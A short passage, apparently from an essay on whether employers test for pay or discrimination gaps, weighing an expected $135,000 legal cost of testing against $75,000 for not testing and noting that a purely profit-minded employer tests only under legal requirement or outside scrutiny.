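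Protection still wouldn't be enough by itself. In the example above, it would bring the chance of losing in court back to 5% and the expected cost of testing down to $135,000, which is still well above the $75,000 cost of not testing. An employer that cares only about money would test if the law required it to, or if outsiders were likely enough to find the gap first.
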